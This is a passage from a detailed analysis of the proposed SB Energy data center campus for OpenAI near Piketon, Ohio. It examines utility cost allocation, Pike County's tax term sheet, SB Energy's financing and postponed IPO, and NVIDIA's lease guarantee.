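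Consumer advocates think oversight of this spending is too weak. In July, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026) asked PJM how utilities would fund later investments that follow from a single customer's request, and whether existing customers need those expansions at all. That month, advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large loads in PJM had failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Consumers' Counsel has also waited three years for FERC to rule on its complaint about local transmission. It argues that AEP, FirstEnergy and other Ohio utilities have planned over $4.3 billion in local transmission during that time without adequate oversight (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*).

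### Buying the electricity

Ohio customers can choose who supplies their electricity. AEP Ohio buys power at auction for those who don't choose, mostly households and small businesses. A data center that suddenly joined this group could raise the price for everyone in it, because AEP Ohio would have to buy much more power at short notice. Suppliers would also charge extra in advance to cover that risk.

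PUCO dealt with this in August 2026. A data center that wants to return to default service now has to give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice. AEP Ohio will then buy electricity for the data center separately, in a stand-alone auction or on the spot market, and charge the data center the full cost. This is a strong protection that doesn't depend on SB Energy's goodwill.

But it covers only the electricity the campus buys, and the campus can also change the price everyone else pays. The same is true of capacity. A 10-gigawatt campus would have to pay for about 9.2 gigawatts of accredited capacity, which would cost about $1.1 billion a year at July's capped price of $325 per megawatt per day. If its demand raised the price by another $10 in a later auction, PJM's other customers would pay roughly half a billion dollars more a year, and SB Energy would not have to reimburse them.

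Take an Ohio home that has gas heating and uses about 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year. Its peak demand is 3 kilowatts, which PJM's rules convert to 2.77 kilowatts of accredited capacity. Small price increases would have these effects:

| Increase in the wholesale price | Extra cost per home per year |
|---|---|
| Capacity: $10 per megawatt per day, on 2.77 kW | about $10 |
| Electricity: $1 per megawatt-hour | about $11 |
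| Gas for heating: 10 cents per million Btu | about $8 |

These figures are not forecasts of the campus's effect on each price. Nobody has published such an estimate, and the effect depends on how many gas plants open and when. The capacity price is the most volatile of the three, having risen from about $29 for 2024/25 to the cap of $325 for 2028/29. While the price is at the cap, extra demand worsens the shortage without raising the price. But the cap is temporary, and PJM probably won't buy capacity for most of the campus before the auction for 2030/31.

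PJM's market monitor blames data centers for nearly half of recent capacity charges and wants them to bring their own generation. E&E News' *PJM closes in on plan to manage data center growth* reported that a bipartisan group of governors has demanded that PJM do more to control bills.

As a partial remedy for the capacity problem, the White House and the governors proposed that PJM buy new power plants in an emergency auction and charge data centers that haven't brought new capacity or agreed to cut their demand. But PJM bills the companies that serve customers, not the customers themselves, and state law determines how those companies pass on the cost, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. In a May letter, PJM (2026) reminded the governors, including Ohio's Mike DeWine, that they had agreed to use "all available authorities" to make data centers pay. Even if Ohio follows through, the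 agreement covers only the cost of the emergency plants, not ordinary capacity or energy prices.

Gas prices have no equivalent protection, because no regulator charges a large buyer for making gas more expensive for others.

### The claim that bills will fall

The Energy Department expects energy prices to fall because the project would add generation, strengthen the grid, and make spare power and transmission capacity available to other customers.

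The argument that the campus could lower other customers' *transmission* charges is reasonable. If the full campus paid $840 million a year and its new lines cost $546 million, the remaining $290 million or so could help pay for AEP's older network. Spreading that amount over the roughly 32 gigawatts of other demand PJM expects in AEP's territory would save a home with a 3-kilowatt peak about $27 a year. The saving depends on SB Energy's dedicated rate, which is undisclosed, and other customers would save nothing if that rate covered only the company's own lines.

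The case for lower *power* prices is much weaker. Even at 90 percent availability, the gas plants would produce less electricity than a campus drawing 10 gigawatts would use. That would leave little to sell to others, and adding more demand than supply normally raises prices. If the capacity price rose by $27 per megawatt per day, it would cancel the saving on transmission, and the price has changed by much more than that in recent auctions.

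The project is more likely to raise Ohio's electricity bills than to lower them, though bills could still fall for other reasons, such as new plants elsewhere or fewer data centers than PJM expects. The effect should be greatest around 2030, before most of the gas plants open. SB Energy could make an increase less likely by opening the plants before the data centers or by agreeing to cut its demand at peak times.

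The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay large power bills, was friendlier to the project in August than it had been to the tariff. It called the campus a test of whether a major development can "avoid sticking existing customers with the bill". OpenAI has promised an annual report on the project's energy use, but the report will not show how the campus affects power prices.

### Pike County's tax agreement

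Pike County's proposed "Pike County and SBE Term Sheet" of 18 November would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. The exemption would also cover the campus substations and distribution equipment that serve those buildings, but not the power plants or the utility transmission lines, which would be taxed as normal.

SB Energy has promised to cover yearly costs that include AEP's property tax on the lines, so in principle it would pay that tax through AEP's charges. Tax revenue from the gas plants is less certain, because local governments can't tax federal property and the plants' most likely owner is a company that the US government controls. Such a company wouldn't necessarily be exempt, but it could claim to be.

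In place of property tax on the buildings, SB Energy would make payments worth $1.5 billion if it completes all 17:

- $120 million in four installments, from the signing of a development agreement to September 2029, whether or not any building is operating
- about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years

With only two buildings, the total would fall to about $282 million. The annual payment also looks low compared with the tax it replaces. Owners of commercial property in Ohio commonly owe around 1.5 percent of its value in tax each year, or $15 million on a $1 billion building. A building with room for 472 megawatts of computing could easily be worth more than $1 billion.

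SB Energy would pay another $300 million in three equal parts as it finances the first, third and fifth buildings. This money depends on a new county port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax.

The largest item is a guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in local sales tax, roughly half of the whole package, which the county values at $3 billion to $4 billion. Ohio doesn't charge property tax on business equipment such as computers, so sales tax is the county's main way to earn money from the chips. If the state exempts the campus from sales tax on them, SB Energy would still pay part of the county's share. The conditions are unsettled because the company is still talking to the state.

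None of these sums is binding yet. Salley reported that the commissioners approved the term sheet at the first meeting where they had seen all of it. Their lawyer told residents that no money would come before a definitive agreement. On 24 November, about 100 people filled a public session in Waverly. Salley's *Do our lives not matter?* (2026) reports that residents spoke about their land, health and homes. Five days later, the county was still negotiating and more of the figures were yet to come, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

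## Whether SB Energy can deliver the campus and its power

Pike County's payments, AEP's line charges and OpenAI's first 800 megawatts all depend on SB Energy, which has 223 employees and has never opened a data center. It knows how to build large power projects, but not the kind planned for this campus, and it needs far more money than it has.

### From solar farms to data centers

SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer. The startup directory Parsers VC lists five solar projects, totaling 1.7 gigawatts, that it began building in California and Texas in 2020. By June 2026 it had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and batteries running in those two states, so it has evidently finished most of what it began. Its power portfolio, including projects under construction or contract, totals 5.5 gigawatts.

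Latitude Media reported that SB Energy turned to data centers only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and runs them. SB Energy now has two data centers under construction in Texas. The smaller, Cosmos, is on a former 3M site near Austin, and its customer is SoftBank itself. SB Energy expects its first data center revenue to come from Cosmos, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026).

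The larger one, in Milam County, is for OpenAI. SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), described that lease in January as 1.2 gigawatts, while Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026) lists 753 megawatts of IT load. The first figure is 1.6 times the second, and cooling and losses alone can't explain that gap, so the contracted part may be smaller than the original plan.

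| | SB Energy's record | Ohio plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in operation | None | 17 buildings by 2032 |
| Data centers under construction | 803 MW of IT load | None of the 8,024 MW |
| Power plants | 2.2 GW operating, all solar and batteries | 9.2 GW of gas, from a SoftBank affiliate |

The Ohio campus would have ten times the IT load of the two Texas sites combined. A single Ohio building would be more than nine times as large as Cosmos.

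Some of SB Energy's solar experience carries over, since it has bought land, connected plants to the grid and signed long power contracts. But a solar farm consists of thousands of small identical parts, and a developer can switch it on section by section. SB Energy has never built a gas plant, which needs a few enormous machines, a pipeline and an air permit. Its affiliate SoftBank isn't known for building gas plants either, so SB Energy will have to rely on experienced contractors.

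### What SB Energy told investors

Almost all of SB Energy's revenue still comes from selling power. The company took in $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, up 66.4 percent from a year earlier, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Quartr reports $177.1 million for the first nine months, up from $164.1 million a year earlier. These figures imply that third-quarter revenue was about $38 million, less than half that of the same quarter in 2025, which is a surprising drop for a solar company in summer.

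Most of the $1.9 billion nine-month loss involved no cash. About $1.2 billion came from revaluing warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and $594 million was stock-based pay. Without such items the loss was $117 million.

SB Energy expects far more revenue in the future. It puts the revenue from its signed contracts at $439 billion, including $430 billion from data centers, and expects to spend $176 billion over about six years to earn it, including $173 billion on data centers. Customers provide the servers and chips, and SB Energy supplies everything else, including the racks.

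If each megawatt costs and earns the same in Ohio as in Texas, the Ohio campus accounts for about $157 billion of the spending and $390 billion of the rent. One building would cost about $9.3 billion and bring in $1.15 billion a year.

SB Energy will spend the money years before it collects most of the rent. Only about a tenth of the data center revenue should arrive within six years, according to a Reuters Breakingviews analysis cited in 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. That is about $43 billion, a quarter of what SB Energy plans to spend in the same period.

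SB Energy warned investors in its registration statement that there is "no assurance" that PORTS-Pike or any other project will be finished on time "or at all", according to Latitude Media. It also warned that nobody has yet financed, built or contracted for the gas plants, and that their developer and owner is responsible for getting the permits. The Japanese loans of April cover less than 6 percent of the cost, which is probably why SB Energy does not count the plants as financed.

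SB Energy also said it is investing in the early development of large gas plants "to supply our data centers", but did not say the money was for plants in Ohio. Latitude Media found this vagueness odd, because the campus can't succeed without the gas plants. The vagueness is probably deliberate, because if the plants are late, SB Energy can say it never promised investors it would build them. It and SoftBank did, however, promise Ohio 10 gigawatts of new generation.

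SB Energy also warned that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI has leased more than 99 percent of the company's data center capacity, measured by IT load, and SoftBank has leased the rest.

### Where the money would come from

SB Energy's financing has five layers, and it has secured only part of them:

1. **Private investment.** SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares Management put in more than $1.8 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Bloomberg. That includes the $1 billion from SoftBank and OpenAI in January.
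2. **OpenAI's warrants.** These bring in almost no cash. SB Energy gave them to OpenAI for becoming the main tenant in Milam County.
3. **NVIDIA's investment.** NVIDIA has agreed to put in $1.5 billion through a prepaid forward contract, under which it pays first and gets its shares later. It would buy another $1.5 billion of shares alongside the public offering, at the offering price.
4. **The public share offering.** SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion.
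5. **Debt.** Nearly everything else has to come from lenders.

The warrants let OpenAI buy close to 4 million shares for one cent each, and about 1.73 million of them vest when the offering is complete, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June. SB Energy will book their cost as a reduction in rent over the lease term, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, so they are in effect a discount. At $3.6 billion, the discount would be roughly a tenth of the Milam County rent, if OpenAI pays the same per megawatt there as in Ohio.

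At the end of September, SB Energy had just under $1 billion of unrestricted cash, another $1.2 billion of restricted cash, and $4.6 billion of debt, about $1.2 billion of it due within a year. Two Ohio buildings, enough to use the first 800 megawatts, would cost around $18.5 billion.

Lenders to a project like this usually want the owner to pay for part of it. If they covered 80 percent, SB Energy would have to provide about $1.9 billion for each building. A $7 billion offering plus NVIDIA's $3 billion would then cover SB Energy's share of at most five buildings, if the company spent none of the money on Texas, salaries or solar farms.

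The interest rate matters even more than the size of the offering. Suppose SB Energy borrowed the whole $157 billion for Ohio and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over the 20-year lease. The rent would average about $19.5 billion a year.

| Interest rate | Yearly payments to lenders | Left from the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $13.7 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 7% | $14.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 9.75% | $18.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
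| 12% | $21.1 billion | Nothing; $1.6 billion short |

SoftBank agreed in September to pay 9.75 percent on a seven-and-a-half-year dollar bond, 金融界 reported. In October, bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, traded at a yield of 15.76 percent. SB Energy has a shorter record in data centers than CoreWeave, so it needs someone with better credit to guarantee the rent.

### NVIDIA's guarantee

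NVIDIA has agreed to do that for the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT load, or nine of the 17 buildings. The contract is a residual value guarantee. It works much like the promise behind a car lease, as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains:

1. OpenAI defaults on the lease of a building that is already in service.
2. SB Energy looks for a new tenant or a buyer.
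3. If the building brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, NVIDIA pays the difference.
4. OpenAI owes NVIDIA whatever NVIDIA paid.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the guaranteed minimum were $8 billion and a new lease were worth $5 billion, NVIDIA would pay the $3 billion difference. It could try to recover that from OpenAI, but OpenAI might not have the money if it had just defaulted on its rent.

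NVIDIA's total payments can't exceed $105 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in July that the company was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion.

The guarantee covers only part of the power payments. NVIDIA describes its support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" plus a residual-value commitment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the contract, which NVIDIA attached to its quarterly report, ties the guarantee to a lease, a power purchase agreement and a transmission agreement. The Next Web's headline is therefore right about the legal form, but the guaranteed minimum value includes what OpenAI would have owed for electricity and transmission as well as lease costs.

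This probably explains why the cap is so high. At SB Energy's average cost, nine buildings would cost about $83 billion to build, or $22 billion less than the cap.

The contract also partly shows how OpenAI will buy its power. A "Power Affiliate" is to commit to a "GridCo" so that the transmission upgrades get finished, and the power purchase agreement covers retail electricity. GridCo is most likely AEP Ohio or a sister company, and the Power Affiliate is presumably related to SB Energy. If so, OpenAI would buy its electricity from its landlord or a related company, and NVIDIA's money could help cover the charges on AEP's lines if OpenAI left. That would be some comfort to AEP's other customers, but NVIDIA seems to have made its promise to the landlord, so AEP would still depend on SB Energy to pass the money on.

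NVIDIA can clearly afford the guarantee today. NVIDIA (2026) reported $74.4 billion of cash from operations in six months, and at that pace it would generate the full $105 billion in less than nine months. It also has a strong motive, because it expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips installed in the first nine buildings.

The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that NVIDIA would most likely have to pay when the buildings were hard to rent, because a collapse of OpenAI would trigger the payout and probably come with weak demand from other AI labs. No one has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts, so there is no earlier price to use as a guide.

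NVIDIA answers that cloud companies, other labs and ordinary businesses all use its chips and could take over the space. I think whether they would depends on why OpenAI stops paying. If OpenAI loses customers to a rival, the rival will need computing power and may want a building with a working grid connection. If demand for AI is lower than the industry expected, there may be no tenant willing to pay close to the old rent. A reliable power supply would help in both cases, since the building is worth little without one.

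The other eight buildings have no guarantor yet. SiliconANGLE reported that NVIDIA has an option to cover them too, and that OpenAI has to find another guarantor if NVIDIA declines. Few companies could take on a commitment of that size.

### If the power comes late

SB Energy would bear most of the cost of a delay. OpenAI pays rent only for finished capacity, and NVIDIA's guarantee takes effect for each building when it goes into service, between 2028 and 2030. A building without electricity would almost certainly not count as in service, so SB Energy would have neither a paying tenant nor a guarantor for it until the power arrives.

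If SB Energy financed a $9.3 billion building entirely with debt at 7 percent, it would owe about $650 million in interest for each year the finished building stood unopened. It would also miss $1.15 billion of rent a year. That rent may only be postponed if the 20 years of rent start on the day the building opens, but SB Energy would not recover the interest.

Public accounts of the leases don't mention a final delivery date, damages for lateness or a right for OpenAI to cancel, though large data center leases often include all three. A tenant typically gets free rent after a certain delay and can cancel after a longer one, and the landlord sometimes gets more time if the utility caused the delay. That exception would be important at Piketon, where other companies build the lines and the gas plants. If a late gas plant counts as SB Energy's fault, the company bears a risk it has told investors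 it doesn't control.

SB Energy will also sign service level agreements with its data center customers, according to Renaissance Capital. These agreements normally set how reliable the power and cooling must be and what the landlord owes for outages, so power failures could still cost the company money after a building opens.

The table sets out who would lose money first. It assumes that NVIDIA does not extend its guarantee.

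| Event | Who loses first | NVIDIA's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A finished building has no power | SB Energy and its lenders | Not yet in effect |
| OpenAI drops a building before it opens | SB Energy and its lenders | Not yet in effect |
| OpenAI defaults on one of the first nine after opening | NVIDIA, for the part it guarantees | Pays the shortfall, up to the cap |
| OpenAI defaults on one of the other eight after opening | SB Energy or a new guarantor | Doesn't apply |

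Lenders will notice the first two rows because they have to put up money during construction, when NVIDIA's guarantee isn't in effect. They will want evidence that the campus will have power. AEP's 800-megawatt connection is decent evidence for the first two buildings, but so far there are only plans for powering the later ones.

### The postponed share offering

SB Energy announced that it had applied to list on Nasdaq under the ticker SBE and planned an offer to small investors in Britain. It aimed to start trading as early as September, but on 22 October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until December or even 2027.

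The banks valued SB Energy at about $60 billion. Investors objected mainly that this price rested entirely on expected rent from data centers, when the company had none running. The valuation was also more than 200 times SB Energy's annualized first-half revenue, though that comparison is a little unfair because the revenue comes from solar farms and the valuation from data centers that don't exist yet.

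The timing was also bad because investors had grown wary of companies that borrow heavily to build for AI. The Australian cloud company Firmus withdrew its own offering in October. The Information's source said SB Energy's executives were waiting to see how shares in the AI company Anthropic would do, and might go ahead with their offering in December if the shares did well.

SB Energy is still pursuing a share offering, and on 19 November it updated its registration statement with results through September. American rules generally allow a company to sell shares on September accounts until about mid-February, so the update would allow an offering in December or January. But in early December there was no public sign of a price range or a date. AI-related shares had fallen further since October, and an offering in 2027 looks more likely than one before the end of the year.

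SB Energy's own figures may also point to a lower valuation. OpenAI's warrants gained about $1.9 billion from January to June, but SB Energy's warrant charge for the nine months to September was only $1.2 billion, so the warrants apparently lost around $700 million in the third quarter, before the worst of the sell-off.

Delaying the offering by a few months wouldn't stop construction of the first buildings. SoftBank could invest or lend more money, and NVIDIA's prepaid $1.5 billion doesn't seem to depend on the offering, though the second $1.5 billion does. A long delay would force SB Energy to rely on SoftBank for money, which is itself paying nearly 10 percent to borrow, or to start fewer buildings at a time.

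### One company for the buildings and the power

SB Energy calls its approach "power-first". It finds a site with a good grid connection, arranges the power, and then designs and builds the data center to fit. Piketon, which has power lines left over from the uranium plant, is a good example of the sites it looks for. A good argument for this approach is that a single developer can coordinate the data center and power schedules and shift money to whichever is behind. When separate companies build the two, each has reason to wait until the other has committed, and either can end up with an expensive asset that is useless on its own.

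In Ohio, though, SB Energy isn't really that single developer. It loses rent if the lines or the gas plants are late, as an integrated company would, but it can't order AEP or SoftBank's affiliate to hurry. SoftBank could do more because it controls both SB Energy and the affiliate, so any successful coordination at Piketon will come mostly from SoftBank.

The same few companies also have several roles in the arrangement. OpenAI is SB Energy's tenant and shareholder. NVIDIA is a shareholder, the guarantor and the only chip supplier. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy and a large stake in OpenAI. It issued about $11 billion of bonds in September, mainly to pay for its OpenAI investment, so it is borrowing to fund a company that will pay rent to its own subsidiary.

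Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble. NVIDIA denies that the financing is circular, saying OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI earns enough from its customers. If it doesn't, OpenAI's rent payments, NVIDIA's chip sales and SoftBank's ability to borrow would weaken together. Unlike a developer with ten tenants, which could lose one and carry on, SB Energy would have no one outside this group to rely on.

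Shared ownership may help with smaller problems, such as a late substation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* points out that the warrants align OpenAI's interests with its landlord's, and a tenant that owns part of its landlord has some reason to be patient. But $5.5 billion is less than four months of rent on the finished Ohio campus, so the warrants wouldn't keep OpenAI in buildings it no longer needed.

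The 17 separate leases are better protection because SB Energy can stop after a few buildings if the financing, the power supply or the tenant falls through. Someone would still have to pay for any power lines and gas plants already built.
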